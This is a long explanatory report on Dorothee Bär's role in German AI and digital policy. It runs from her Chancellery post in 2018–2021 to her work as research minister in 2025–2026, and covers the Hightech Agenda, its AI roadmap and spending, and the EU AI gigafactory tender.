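# Dorothee Bär on AI policy as German research minister

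## Bär's career and digital policy before 2025

Dorothee Bär (born 1978) is a German politician of the Christian Social Union (CSU), the Bavarian party that forms a single group with the Christian Democrats (CDU) in the Bundestag, the federal parliament. Since 6 May 2025 she has been Federal Minister of Research, Technology and Space, and artificial intelligence is one of the technologies her ministry promotes. It is the first ministry she has led, though she served in government as a deputy or coordinator from 2013 to 2021. Journalists often called her the "digital minister" in the second half of that period, but Germany had no digital ministry then, and other people did much of the government's work on AI.

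Bär joined the CSU in 1994 and entered the Bundestag in 2002. From 2009 to 2013 she was the CDU/CSU group's spokeswoman on families, senior citizens, women and youth. According to the Bundesregierung's *Dorothee Bär*, the official CV from her years in the Chancellery, she has chaired the CSU's network council since 2010 and CSUnet, a party group for internet policy, since 2011. After the 2013 election, she and Brigitte Zypries of the Social Democrats (SPD) led the working group on digital policy in the coalition talks. That December she became parliamentary state secretary, a deputy to the minister, at the Federal Ministry of Transport and Digital Infrastructure. She led the digital working group again after the 2017 election, this time with Helge Braun of the CDU and Lars Klingbeil of the SPD. On 14 March 2018 she became Minister of State for Digitalisation, a new post in the Chancellery,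 which Braun now headed.

### What a Minister of State could decide

A Minister of State is a member of the government who ranks below a federal minister and has no department. The industry association Bitkom (2018) welcomed the new post on 5 March, before Bär took it up, and asked that it come with "all rights and resources". Bitkom's president, Achim Berg, wanted among other things a "digital proviso" on every law that involved digital questions, presumably a right to check or hold up such bills.

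She does not seem to have got it. The Chancellery gave its fullest account of her job in June 2021, near the end of her term, in the Deutscher Bundestag's *Innovationen und Digitalisierungsprojekte der Bundesregierung* (2021), a reply to Green members of parliament. The Greens had asked which digital projects she led, and the Chancellery named none. It wrote that each ministry leads projects in its own field and the Chancellery brings them together. It described Bär's role as preparing the meetings of the "digital cabinet", a committee of all the federal ministers under Chancellor Angela Merkel, with a group of state secretaries, and pressing ministries for progress or mediating between them. The digital cabinet met six times during the term, besides two cabinet retreats, and Bär sat in on its meetings.

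According to the Chancellery, Bär also steered ministries towards a common data strategy, followed the development of the Corona-Warn-App and sought an approach that would work across the EU, represented Germany in G7 meetings on digital policy, and campaigned for video game subsidies. Most of these examples involve accompanying, promoting or holding a dialogue, but an initiative she began for clearer rules on when influencers must label advertising led to a change in the law on unfair competition. A Minister of State could therefore get a law changed, provided that a ministry with the power to draft one took up the idea.

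Bär also shared the coordination of digital policy with Braun, who oversaw it in the Chancellery, and with a new department under Eva Christiansen, which did much of the work. Early on, members of parliament asked how the three divided it and whether Bär would get a budget for projects, in a question the Deutscher Bundestag printed. The division never became very clear. The 2021 reply lists the data strategy, the #WirVsVirus hackathon, a training fellowship for officials and the digital identity project under both Bär's activities and Braun's.

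Bär's office was small. The Chancellery got 31 new posts for digital policy in 2018, five of them for Bär, according to the government's reply to the liberal FDP in the Deutscher Bundestag's *Pläne der Bundesregierung zur Digitalisierung* (2018). The reply's table of funding for new digital units does not list her office. It shows that Christiansen's department had about 1 million euros in 2018 and had asked for about 2.4 million for 2019, while a labour ministry think tank on digital work was due to get 3 million. In 2021 the Greens said that Bär had no budget of her own, and the Chancellery did not dispute it.

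Bär had trouble even finding out what the ministries were spending on digital policy. In November 2019 she reported on the federal budget to the Bundestag's committee on the digital agenda. Members of parliament said in a later question, printed by the Deutscher Bundestag, that the session had shown that no office in the government could identify which budget lines served digital policy. In October 2020 the committee heard that a survey of the ministries would provide the answer. The Greens complained, in a question that the Bundesregierung (2021) answered the following March, that only three of the 14 ministries had reported, in papers marked for official use only, and that Bär again had no overview to present. They added that the government had managed to compile such figures in 2020, when the Greens had formally asked for them. This is an opposition party's account, but the ministries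 seem at least as much at fault as Bär, since they had the figures and were not obliged to give them to her.

Bär also had a group of advisers, the Innovation Council, which she chaired with the start-up investor Frank Thelen. It first met in the Chancellery in May 2018. Schahinian (2018) reported in *Digital Council to take Germany forward digitally* that Merkel's separate Digital Council had ten honorary members, who were to meet the chancellor at least twice a year. The Digital Council's proposals went to the digital cabinet, and at least one led to a working group on staffing, since about 40 percent of federal officials were approaching retirement. The Innovation Council is much harder to trace. The Chancellery omitted it when the FDP asked about all the new digital bodies in November 2018, and again when describing Bär's work in 2021. It probably served to exchange ideas with founders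 and investors, and there is no sign that it decided anything about money or law.

### Flying taxis

Bär became widely known through an interview on 5 March 2018, nine days before she took office, on *heute journal*, the evening news programme of the broadcaster ZDF. She argued that digital policy meant more than laying broadband. The programme summed up her answer in a tweet, reproduced by the technology blog Basic Thinking (2018), that included the possibility of getting about by flying taxi among the "topics that should really occupy us".

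Bär had only raised a possibility, but within months it was being reported as a plan. In July, Basic Thinking itself wrote that she had announced she wanted to introduce flying taxis in Germany. People online laughed at the idea. Hannover Messe, the industrial trade fair, recalled in a later article that critics thought the country's digital infrastructure was a far more urgent problem. The criticism had some force in her case because she had just spent four years in the ministry responsible for broadband.

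Bär did not back down on flying taxis. In December 2018 the left-leaning Berlin daily taz published an interview with her from its magazine FUTURZWEI under the quotation "Flugtaxis sprengen Ihre Fantasie" (roughly, "Flying taxis are too much for your imagination"), which is presumably hers.

Others turned the idea into policy. In June 2018 the federal government chose Ingolstadt, in Bavaria, for trials with Airbus and Audi, and the transport minister, Andreas Scheuer, declared that flying taxis were no longer a pipe dream, according to Clean Energy Wire's *Germany picks home city of carmaker Audi to test flying taxis* (2018). Bavaria adopted an air mobility strategy with its own test site. That November, the FDP (2018) pointed out that Volocopter, a manufacturer from Bruchsal in south-western Germany, was testing its prototype in Dubai rather than in Germany, and that Bär had talked about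 flying taxis while the legal framework for operating them was missing. Aviation law was the transport ministry's responsibility, so Bär could not have supplied that framework herself.

For a few years, the people who had laughed at flying taxis seemed to have been wrong. Arnold (2021) reported in *When will Air Cabs become Reality?* that staff at Volocopter talked about the "Dorothee Bär moment". Six years after its first paper on the subject in 2018, the Büro für Technikfolgen-Abschätzung beim Deutschen Bundestag, parliament's technology assessment office, judged that the first flying taxis were close to approval and commercial use. It also noted that they resemble small aircraft and helicopters far more than cars.

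Germany's two well-known air taxi manufacturers, Volocopter and Lilium, both filed for insolvency in late 2024. In March of that year, Basic Thinking (2024) reported that the federal government and Bavaria would support Volocopter with 150 million euros, although PricewaterhouseCoopers had rated the investment as very risky and the company was already short of cash. Bavaria pulled out in April. Lilium filed for insolvency in October after failing to get a federal loan guarantee, and Volocopter followed in December. A Chinese-owned Austrian aircraft maker later bought Volocopter's business.

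Bär was right that flying taxis were a serious field of engineering, though her critics were also right that Germany had more immediate problems. The episode is weak evidence about her policy, because others were responsible for the trials, the missing rules and the state aid. It does show her habit of talking about what a technology might do before anyone had settled who would pay for it or regulate it.

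### The AI strategy of 2018 and its update

The ministries for research, economic affairs and labour wrote Germany's first national AI strategy. On 18 July 2018 the government published twelve pages of key points for it. Fanta and Kurz (2018), in *Eckpunkte für neue KI-Strategie*, criticised the paper for praising AI's blessings, chiefly for German business, with subsidies meant to take the country to the top internationally and public data opened up for commercial use. The key points, published on the website of the economics ministry (BMWi), also address risk. The government wanted to make developers and users aware of AI's ethical and legal limits and to examine whether the legal framework needed further work.

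The economics ministry then invited experts to six workshops and paid a contractor to organise them. The labour ministry held a forum on work and the labour market. In November 2018 the cabinet debated and adopted the AI strategy at its retreat in Potsdam. The government pledged about 3 billion euros up to 2025 and at least 100 additional professorships in AI. In December 2020 it updated the strategy and raised the sum to 5 billion euros, taking the extra money from its pandemic stimulus package.

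The 2019 budget provided a modest first instalment, a central line of 50 million euros to strengthen AI measures. When members of parliament asked which projects it was for, the Bundesregierung replied that the ministries concerned were still agreeing on how to divide it. The 50 million came on top of whatever the ministries spent on AI from their own budgets, so it understates the total. This division also shows that the 3 billion euros was far from a single fund under one body's control.

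Results are harder to establish than pledges because the Chancellery mostly monitored whether measures had begun. In 2021 it reported that over 90 percent of the steps in its general digital strategy were running or finished, but gave no separate figures. For the data strategy adopted that January, it reported that over 70 percent of the measures were running and about 5 percent were finished. The most durable result for AI came after Bär had left the Chancellery. Since July 2022, the federal government and the states have permanently funded five university AI research centres, in Berlin, Munich, Tübingen, Dresden/Leipzig and Dortmund/Bonn.

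In a 2021 reply describing Bär's work, the Chancellery credited her with steering the general digital strategy and the data strategy between ministries. It mentioned the AI strategy elsewhere in the reply, as a decision of the Potsdam retreat, and did not connect it with her. The Chancellery said its examples were only a selection, so the omission does not prove that she had no part in the AI strategy. She belonged to the group that met in Potsdam, and preparing such meetings was part of her job. But the ministries handled the workshops, the drafting and the money, and no document identifies her as an author of the strategy or its update, so the professorships and the billions in funding cannot be credited to her.

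### Her own statements on AI

Bär's contribution to AI policy in these years was mostly advocacy. In early 2019 she spoke in the Bundestag's debate on the government's digital strategy, and a member of the public later used the freedom of information law to ask for the evidence behind her speech. The Chancellery quoted the request in its reply that April (Bundeskanzleramt, 2019). According to the requester, Bär said that German research played a leading role in AI, that AI was the most important driver of innovation, and that it was already ploughing up whole industries and markets. The requester also reported that she mentioned a project to improve breast cancer detection. This wording comes from a listener's notes and may be stronger than her own.

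They fit with what she was telling business audiences. In March 2019 she gave an interview to the magazine of the Bavarian employers' association, and the editorial in the vbw Unternehmermagazin (2019) summarised her message that people should seize the opportunities of digitalisation instead of always seeing the risks. The *taz* interview of December 2018 was also about AI and the fears it arouses. Her claim about German research is a little hard to reconcile with the government's 2018 aims, because if Germany already led in AI research, it is not obvious why the government needed a strategy to get to the top. The usual answer in German politics is that the country does good research but fails to turn it into products, which would also explain why she spent so much time with founders.

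In the 2021 election campaign, the CDU's candidate for chancellor, Armin Laschet, made Bär the only CSU member of his team of eight. The CDU and CSU lost, and in December the new coalition abolished her post of Minister of State for Digitalisation. The CDU/CSU (2022) group, by then in opposition, noted that the Chancellery had to hand its operational digital projects to the enlarged ministry for digital affairs and transport. Bär returned to her older subject, serving from 2021 to 2025 as the parliamentary group's deputy chair responsible for family and culture, according to the VolkswagenStiftung's *Dorothee Bär*, a short conference biography. When Friedrich Merz made her research minister in May 2025, she had not held a digital post in government or in the parliamentary group's leadership for more than three years.

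## The new ministry and the AI plans of the Hightech Agenda, 2025–2026

On 6 May 2025, the day Bär took office, Merz reorganised the ministries in a decree, *Organisationserlass des Bundeskanzlers* (2025), published three days later in the Bundesgesetzblatt, the federal law gazette. The old Ministry of Education and Research became the Federal Ministry of Research, Technology and Space (BMFTR) and gave up schools, vocational training and lifelong learning. From the economics ministry it took over the space programme, the principles of innovation and technology policy, the development of digital technologies and SPRIND, the federal agency for breakthrough innovations. It also became responsible for two subjects Bär had promoted in earlier jobs, video games and "advanced air mobility", which includes flying taxis.

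Two other items on the list mattered more for AI. One was the "Hightech-Agenda", an innovation programme the government had yet to write. The other was "gigafactories", presumably the very large AI data centres the EU wants to co-finance.

### Three ministries for AI

The decree mentions AI by name only once, in a line about the EU AI Act. Merz moved lead responsibility for implementing that law from the justice ministry to a new Ministry for Digital Affairs and State Modernisation (BMDS) under Karsten Wildberger. Wildberger also took charge of general digital policy, data law, digital infrastructure and the digital economy. Unlike Bär when she was Minister of State, he was given the right to approve all major IT spending in the federal administration, apart from defence and some security and tax bodies.

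The decree mentions neither data centres nor subsidies for AI in industry. Wildberger has ended up with most of the responsibility for data centres, and by May 2026 his ministry had one unit for AI and another for computing infrastructure, according to its organisation chart (BMDS, 2026). However, Bär is responsible for the gigafactories, which are also data centres. The day after the decree, the industry association Bitkom (2025) listed AI among the digital ministry's subjects, which was a fair reading of Wildberger's part of the text alone.

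Industrial subsidies stayed largely with Katherina Reiche's economics ministry, and this is where the overlap with Bär's ministry, the BMFTR, is clearest. Reiche's ministry has its own funding line for IPCEI AI, a European project to develop specialised AI models for industry. (An IPCEI, or Important Project of Common European Interest, is an EU category that lets member states subsidise joint projects more freely than usual.) The project also counts as a measure of the Hightech Agenda, which the BMFTR leads, and the BMFTR runs its own programme for AI in manufacturing. A small company that wants advice on AI can go to a service centre funded by the BMFTR, a "Mittelstand-Digital" centre of the economics ministry or a "future centre" of the labour ministry. The government plans to connect these networks better rather than merge them.

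Some of the boundaries between ministries took time to settle. Merz had given the ministers until 1 August 2025 to report the remaining details to the Chancellery. The government wrote in a reply printed by the Deutscher Bundestag that the digital ministry was still negotiating with the other ministries over units and posts.

Bär is responsible for research funding and the main innovation programme, Wildberger for the AI Act and most of the digital infrastructure, and Reiche for much of the funding for companies. Bär's position is far stronger than the one she had in the Chancellery, but most of the larger AI projects still need the cooperation of at least one colleague.

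### What the Agenda promised

The cabinet adopted the Hightech Agenda on 30 July 2025. In a statement to parliament the following February, the Bundesregierung (2026) called it a "radical new start", arguing that earlier strategies had set a broad framework while this one sets priorities. The six priorities are AI, quantum technologies, microelectronics, biotechnology, fusion and climate-neutral energy, and climate-neutral mobility. In her foreword to the BMFTR's *Hightech Agenda Deutschland*, Bär writes that Germany must now invest massively and become a top technology country again. She presents research as a source of technological sovereignty, the ability to develop or obtain key technologies without depending one-sidedly on others, and adds that this does not mean giving up partnerships.

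The AI chapter makes the usual German diagnosis. It counts research "at the top global level", good industrial data and experience with robots among the country's strengths. Among the weaknesses are slow transfer into applications, the absence of any large AI developer, and dependence on chips, cloud services and software from outside Europe. Three goals follow:

- Germany wants to generate ten percent of its economic output "on an AI basis" by 2030, raise labour productivity and make AI an important tool in central fields of research and application.
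- It will "measurably" improve the availability and usability of algorithms, data, computers, software tools and AI chips.
- It will become "a central player" in the next generation of AI and in global competition.

The ten percent target is the hardest to define. German GDP is somewhat over 4 trillion euros a year, so ten percent would be more than 400 billion. The Agenda cites studies that put the additional value from AI at 300 to 400 billion euros a year. The target therefore presumably includes existing production that merely uses AI, and whether Germany meets it depends on how much AI use is enough for production to count. Over 60 percent of employees already use AI at work, according to the same chapter, so under a generous definition Germany may have met the target before the cabinet adopted it.

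There is no obvious way to monitor the Hightech Agenda's progress. The Commission of Experts for Research and Innovation (Expertenkommission Forschung und Innovation, EFI), which reports to the government every year, examined the problem in its *Gutachten zu Forschung, Innovation und technologischer Leistungsfähigkeit Deutschlands 2026* (2026). It found that trade and value-added statistics can be sorted by industry but not by the Agenda's key technologies. It suggested measuring how widely the technologies spread instead, for example by analysing the websites of organisations that develop or use them.

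The flagship measures are more concrete. For 2025, the BMFTR promised funding for next-generation AI models and a second stage for the AI service centres. For 2026, it planned a "robotics booster" and the first large projects to bring AI into sectors such as cars, chemicals and medicine, and for 2027, a research programme on software engineering. The government also wanted to bring at least one gigafactory to Germany, take part in IPCEI AI, support AI companies founded by researchers, and host the AI Action Summit, an international conference, before the end of the parliamentary term. According to the introduction, every measure in the document is subject to the available budget.

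### The roadmap of May 2026

The Agenda left the intermediate steps to "roadmaps", which the government was to draw up for each technology with the federal states, companies and researchers. More than 800 people came to the launch event in Berlin in October 2025, where Bär said the Agenda was now one "for the whole country". Version 1.0 of the AI roadmap, *Technologie-Roadmap Künstliche Intelligenz* (2026), appeared in May 2026. It keeps the three goals, adds a fourth on health care, and divides them into 25 milestones, each with a deadline and a list of those responsible.

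For value creation, the government wants 100 model examples of AI transfer by 2028. By 2029, more than half of small and medium-sized manufacturers should use AI in their core processes. By 2030, there should be 4,000 AI start-ups, four times the 2025 figure, and Germany should be a leading market for industrial AI. No milestone measures progress toward the ten percent target.

The capacity goal covers new supercomputers in 2027, a gigafactory in 2028 and a large expansion of data centres by 2030. The gigafactory's planned start of operations has already slipped from mid-2027 in the Agenda to early 2028 in the roadmap.

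The innovation milestones are the boldest. Germany is to provide access to a powerful foundation model (a large general model that others can adapt) in 2027. By 2028, Europe should have at least three "frontier AI labs", which develop their own models and run real products on a large scale. Three systems for particular fields are due by 2029, and "one of the next" top models, systems or tools by 2030.

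That last milestone is loosely worded. The developers may be in Germany or elsewhere in Europe "with German participation", and the result may be a tool instead of a model. The roadmap proposes to judge the result by publication, model size and benchmark results, but sets no threshold for any of them. The start-up target is easy to check, though meeting it would be little evidence that the start-ups are good.

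In health care, the health ministry is responsible for all eight milestones. They include easier use of health data to develop AI (2026), trials of privacy-compliant training (2027) and AI-assisted documentation in more than 70 percent of health and care facilities (2028). The BMFTR appears in none of them, although SPRIND is involved in two.

Bär's ministry is listed in the tables for 15 of the 25 milestones, but it is the only federal ministry listed for just two, the supercomputers and the top model of 2030. SPRIND is the only body listed for the frontier labs. The digital ministry is listed first for data centres and the economics ministry for start-ups. Shared responsibility may well be sensible for a technology with so many uses, but if a milestone fails, several ministers will be able to blame one another.

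### What had started

In spring 2026 the Greens asked the government 56 questions about Bär's first year. Her ministry drafted the answer, which parliament published on 30 April as the Bundesregierung's *Bilanz des ersten Regierungsjahres der Bundesministerin für Forschung, Technologie und Raumfahrt* (2026). An annex lists the Agenda measures that had begun.

Eight of the 50 measures on the list concern AI. Three of these began before Bär took office on 6 May 2025: support for AI companies founded by researchers, the start-up initiative AI Nation, and programmes for AI in the public interest. The five newer ones are IPCEI AI, test environments and legislation for AI in health care, the bid for gigafactories, a package on computing capacity and data skills, and a funding initiative for new AI methods. Across all six key technologies, 23 of the 50 began before that date, so the share of new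 measures is somewhat larger for AI than for the other technologies.

The annex sets a low threshold for "started", since publishing a funding guideline or opening a consultation on a white paper is enough. The gigafactories and IPCEI AI both count as started, although the same answer refers to "intensive preparations" for the gigafactories.

The AI service centres entered their second phase on 1 January 2026, one day after the Agenda's deadline. The initiative for new AI methods is probably at least part of what the Agenda had promised for 2025. The robotics booster and the big transfer projects were missing from the April list, and in May the Hightech Agenda Deutschland roadmap still described both as planned. Neither had missed its 2026 deadline yet, but only seven months remained.

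AI also received surprisingly little attention in the government's publicity. When the government described the first flagship measures in February 2026, it gave headings to quantum computing, microelectronics, gene therapy, biotechnology and fusion. AI came up in a passage on decarbonisation, through a scheme that helps smaller companies save materials and another for environmental projects. The list was only a selection, but AI is the first of the six priorities, and one would expect a government that had already held a big AI launch to mention that launch.

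### The money

The EFI puts the overall budget of the Agenda at 18 billion euros up to 2029. The Agenda sets dates for its AI measures and milestones but no budget for them, whereas the government has promised over 2 billion euros for fusion in this parliamentary term. The 2018 AI strategy did include an overall funding figure.

What exists is the Bundesregierung's answer to the Greens, which gives approximate sums for each technology. Rounded to millions of euros, they are:

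| Technology | Paid out in 2025 | Paid out 1 January to 1 April 2026 | Commitments on 1 April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 204 | 30 | 178 |
| Quantum technologies | 239 | 19 | 205 |
| Microelectronics | 104 | 13 | 83 |
| Biotechnology | 426 | 71 | 429 |
| Fusion and climate-neutral energy | 356 | 33 | 341 |
| Climate-neutral mobility | 144 | 16 | 161 |
| Total | 1,473 | 182 | 1,398 |

AI comes first in the Agenda, but it received only about 14 percent of the payments in 2025, less than biotechnology, energy or quantum technologies.

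A payment is money that has left the federal accounts. A commitment (*Festlegung*) is money the ministry has tied to a particular purpose, usually by approving a grant, and may pay out later as the project incurs costs. New programmes therefore appear in the commitments first. It is unclear from the answer which years the commitments cover or whether they include the 30 million euros already paid, so adding the columns together would be a mistake.

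The 204 million euros for 2025 are a poor measure of Bär's own decisions, because they include four months before she took office and much of the money probably went to projects that her predecessors had approved. Multiplying the 30 million euros for early 2026 by four would probably underestimate the full year, because research grants tend to be paid out late in the year. The same calculation would show a sharp drop for every technology in the table. By 1 April, payments had reached 12 percent of the 2025 total for all six technologies together and 15 percent for AI.

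The government warns that the sums allow only limited conclusions about progress and do not fully cover the BMFTR's work. They exclude cross-cutting measures and the Agenda's other research fields, such as health and defence. They also exclude the basic funding of the big research organisations outside the universities, which do AI work too. The figures are therefore presumably an underestimate, though nobody outside the government can tell by how much.

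Even with that allowance, spending will have to rise steeply to reach 18 billion euros. Spread evenly over 2025 to 2029, that total would be 3.6 billion a year, more than twice what the six technologies received in 2025. The comparison is rough, because the Agenda existed for only five months of that year and the 18 billion may also cover work outside the six fields.

In its report, signed in February 2026, the EFI had asked the government to match each flagship measure with its budget lines, which are scattered over several ministries and special funds, and then to compare planned with actual spending. The April answer does neither. Bär's ministry is now in a similar position to the departments that failed to tell her, when she was Minister of State, what they were spending on digital policy.

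### Delays and disputes

The Greens mainly criticised the Agenda and the 1,000 Heads Plus Programme, which recruits researchers from abroad, as communication exercises that partly fitted well with work already under way. They wrote that when Bär did want something new, it often led to delay and a quarrel between the CDU/CSU and the SPD. As evidence they cited two press reports. One, from 17 December 2025, covered a coalition dispute that was again holding up her high-tech plans, and the other was about student grants rather than AI.

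In its reply, the Bundesregierung wrote that it was united behind the goals of the coalition agreement and that all of the ministry's planned laws were moving forward. It did not discuss the reported disputes. It conceded that some money had remained unspent in 2025 because blocked funds became available late, especially in the special fund for infrastructure and climate neutrality, which pays for much of the Agenda. This supports the part of the Greens' complaint that concerns delay, though the government did not explain why the funds were released late.

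Legislation has been slow too. In almost a year the BMFTR had brought one bill to the cabinet, an amendment that gives research institutes more freedom, including over pay. The research data act, which is meant to open public data to researchers, matters more for AI. The coalition had promised to present it by the end of 2025. The ministry sent a draft to the other ministries on 29 December, and by April it was hoping for a cabinet decision in the summer.

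Five of the Agenda's eight AI measures are new, so the accusation that it is mostly communication seems too harsh. But the measures had produced little by the spring. Asked how much private capital the Agenda had attracted, the government replied that it was too early to say, which is reasonable for a programme nine months old. An estimate of how much the government expects would have been more reassuring.

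The EFI judged the Agenda more favourably than the Greens did, though it was more pessimistic about Germany. It praised the government for acting quickly and called the focus on key technologies an important signal, but it doubted that all six are key technologies. It considers climate-neutral mobility a field of research that draws on several technologies, and it thinks nobody can yet say whether fusion will become a key technology.

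The commission found Germany relatively weak in AI, more in developing and applying new ideas than in research. Between 2010–2012 and 2020–2022, German patent applications for AI grew about fivefold, while American ones grew more than sixfold and Chinese ones more than twentyfold. China also publishes almost seven times as many AI papers as Germany. The commission suspects that the weak patent figures are partly due to poor transfer from research and a shortage of multinational companies in the field. Publicly funded projects can help with transfer, but it is harder to see what a research minister could do about the shortage of companies.

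The EFI also warned that research policy cannot replace good conditions for business, such as competitive taxes and flexible labour law, and that the Agenda will only work if the ministries cooperate. Bär controls neither taxes nor labour law, and she depends on the goodwill of other ministers for much of the rest. The government plans to review the roadmaps for the first time in spring 2027.

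## Computing power, sovereignty and the recruitment of researchers

The government often justifies its spending on AI computers on grounds of technological sovereignty. Bär's version of the idea, in her foreword to the Hightech Agenda of July 2025, is modest in that it allows for partnerships. On this reading, Germany is sovereign if it can choose among suppliers and switch when it has to, even if many of them are foreign.

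Her ministry was blunter that August, when it drafted the Bundesregierung's *Zum möglichen Aufbau einer KI-Gigafabrik in Deutschland* (2025), a reply to the far-right AfD about the planned AI gigafactories. The government wrote that complete independence from technology suppliers outside the EU was probably not a sensible, achievable goal.

On 30 July 2026 Bär also told the business daily *Handelsblatt* that Germany needs first-class AI infrastructure to be "a global technology leader" in the long run, according to Unternehmen-Heute's *Bundesregierung pocht auf Zuschlag für KI-Superrechenzentren*. Leadership is a different aim from sovereignty, since American AI companies lead the world with chips made largely in Taiwan, and a country could own every part of its AI computers without those computers being first-class.

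### The computers already in place

In spring 2026 the Greens asked what progress the government had made on sovereign AI infrastructure since adopting the Hightech Agenda. The government named several real achievements, though most of them date from before Bär took office.

The oldest are the four AI service centres, which the research ministry has funded since 2022. They give researchers and companies, especially smaller firms and start-ups, access to computing power, AI models and advice. Users can also run foreign models there in what the government calls a secure and sovereign environment. This fits Bär's idea of sovereignty well, because the user's data stay on a computer in Germany even if the model is American or Chinese.

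The most impressive is JUPITER, a supercomputer at the Jülich research centre in western Germany. It opened on 5 September 2025 as Europe's first exascale computer, able to perform at least a billion billion calculations per second. In November 2026 it was still among the world's ten most powerful systems, according to *EuroHPC supercomputers confirm Europe's strong position in global rankings* (2026) by EuroHPC JU, the joint undertaking through which the EU and its member states fund such machines. Bär had been in office for four months when JUPITER opened, so her predecessors must have ordered it.

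Germany also has two AI factories, EU-backed centres that combine a supercomputer with support for users. HammerHAI in Stuttgart started in April 2025, a month before Bär became minister, with money from the EU, the federal government and the states of Baden-Württemberg, Bavaria and Saxony. A year later its operators were still buying the computing units. The Jülich AI factory began on 1 November 2025 and extends JUPITER with JARVIS, an experimental system for running trained models (inference). The Jülich factory is the only item on the government's list that started entirely under Bär, though its planning presumably began earlier.

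### From a joint bid to rival bids

Bär's own term as minister will matter for the gigafactories. The European Commission first presented the plan in February 2025, and an informal call drew 77 proposals from across the EU, according to ITPro's *Applications open for EU AI gigafactories*. Each site was to have around 100,000 of the latest AI chips, about four times as many as an AI factory such as JUPITER, according to heise's *Bavaria and Vienna apply as locations for EU-funded AI gigafactories*. In spring 2025, the CDU, CSU and SPD promised in their coalition agreement to bring at least one gigafactory to Germany.

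Five German technology companies had planned to build one together, but their project collapsed in June 2025, partly because SAP and Siemens showed little enthusiasm for declaring an interest, according to *Digitale Souveränität*, a report by the news agency dpa in the Ostfriesen-Zeitung. German companies then prepared to compete with one another. By July 2026 the contenders included Deutsche Telekom, Schwarz Digits (the digital arm of the group that owns the supermarket chain Lidl), and the cloud provider Ionos together with the construction company Hochtief. Impossible Cloud from Hamburg was among the smaller contenders. Polarise (2026), a cloud company from Düsseldorf, announced in August that it intended to bid as part of a consortium.

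Bavaria proposed its own project, "Blue Swan", with the property developer Investa and wants to build it in Schweinfurt. Bavaria's science minister, Markus Blume, said early on that many future users had signed letters of intent. Heise noted that people in the industry do not consider Bavaria an ideal place for such a data centre because industrial electricity is expensive and the grid has bottlenecks. Bär belongs to the same party as Blume, but in her July statement she asked only for a site in Germany.

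The government had not tried to get the German rivals to cooperate. When the AfD asked about this, it replied that a gigafactory is essentially a commercial offer and that steering companies' decisions would not be appropriate. It had held confidential talks with every company that asked for them. This position is defensible, since ministers are not obviously good at judging which companies can work together, but it is slightly at odds with a coalition agreement that had promised the result.

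The EU was slow as well. In August 2025 the German government expected the binding competition to start at the end of that year and the final decision by mid-2026. First the member states had to amend the regulation governing EuroHPC. The Council of the EU (2025) clarified, among other things, how states could put leftover money from the EU's recovery and regional funds into gigafactories. The amended regulation took effect on 20 January 2026, and the call for tenders followed on 30 July, about seven months later than expected.

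Bär welcomed it the same day. She told *Handelsblatt* that a German site was the "clear goal of the federal government" and that the conditions were in place. "Now it is up to the consortia" to win the competition, she said, adding that she was confident of strong German bids.

### Who pays

The EU wants up to seven gigafactories. Public funders are to provide almost 10 billion euros and private investors at least 20 billion. The private share is therefore about two thirds, as the German government had expected a year earlier. The sites come in two sizes. The funding figures below are from the dpa report in the Ostfriesen-Zeitung, and the chip numbers are from the Dutch technology organisation Holland High Tech.

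| | Smaller sites | Larger sites |
|---|---|---|
| Number | up to 4 | up to 3 |
| AI chips per site | at least 75,000 | at least 100,000 |
| EU money per site, first phase | up to 100 million euros | up to 200 million euros |
| EU money per site, second phase | up to 400 million euros | up to 800 million euros |

If all seven sites received the maximum, the EU would pay 1 billion euros in the first phase and 4 billion in the second. Stan (2026) pointed out in *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’* that only about 1 billion euros is committed, presumably for the first phase. The participating states have to supplement the EU money, probably with about the same amount, since the public total is almost 10 billion.

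This may explain why the federal government raised its contribution from about 800 million euros to 1 billion, which the BMFTR announced in August 2026 (*Bund stockt KI-Gigafactory-Förderung auf eine Milliarde Euro auf*, 2026). One billion is exactly enough to match the EU's maximum for one larger site or for two smaller ones. It is also nearly five times what the government paid out for AI under the Hightech Agenda in 2025. A year earlier, the government had only been looking into whether it could contribute at all, so Bär's ministry had made real progress on funding.

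EuroHPC and the participating states will jointly buy computing time from the operators, according to EuroHPC JU's *The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches the AI Gigafactories Call* (2026), so the public money is not simply a construction grant. The operator gets a large, reliable customer but must find others for the rest of its capacity. How much the public side buys, and how much capacity it wants the operator to keep free, therefore matters as much as the headline sum.

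Telekom's chief executive, Tim Höttges, told a press conference in November 2026 that the company was "somewhat disappointed" by the tender, Bernhard reported in *Ausverkauft*. Höttges said the original plan had provided for 30 to 35 percent utilisation, but only for the computing part, which left 10 to 15 percent at most. He seems to mean use that public customers would pay for. Operators would also have to reserve 60 percent of their capacity for the public sector and bear the cost of any that stood idle. Höttges concluded, roughly, that Telekom's investors could not finance this at the moment.

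Höttges is a potential bidder with an interest in better terms, but Telekom knows the market. It opened a commercial AI data centre in Munich in February 2026, at a cost of about 1 billion euros, and by November it had sold all the capacity and was doubling the number of chips. Siemens and Daimler Truck are among the customers. Ferri Abolhassan, the board member responsible, said that money, land and even electricity were available, and that the hard part was finding enough customers to earn back the investment.

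The success in Munich can support either side of the argument about subsidies. It shows that German companies will pay for AI computing close to home, which suggests demand for a gigafactory, but also that a private company will build a data centre for them when the business case is sound. The strongest argument for public money is probably that a gigafactory would be much larger. The expanded Munich centre will draw 20 megawatts, while Höttges said a gigafactory could need hundreds.

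His complaint is awkward for Bär, who had declared in July that the conditions were in place. EuroHPC wrote the tender, and she cannot change it alone. However, the government had said in 2025 that it was working for appropriate conditions at EU level, and the company that looks best placed to build a German gigafactory does not think the conditions are appropriate. Höttges said that Germany urgently needed one or more gigafactories but Telekom did not, and that Telekom wanted to build one if it could make money.

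### The bids in December 2026

In October the Commission moved the deadline from 12 November to 3 December after receiving no bids, according to Economía Digital's *Europa amplía el plazo para las gigafactorías de IA* (2026). Companies rarely submit bids of this size early, and the original deadline was still three weeks away, so the lack of bids was less serious than it sounds.

On 5 November EuroHPC changed the timetable again, this time for only one of the tender's two lots. Bidders for Lot 1 now have until 4 February 2027, so that all member states can complete their budget procedures and commit their money. EuroHPC JU's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026) states that the deadline for Lot 2 remained 3 December. If the lots follow the usual order of the two sizes, Lot 1 is for the smaller sites, and the competition for the larger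 ones has now closed.

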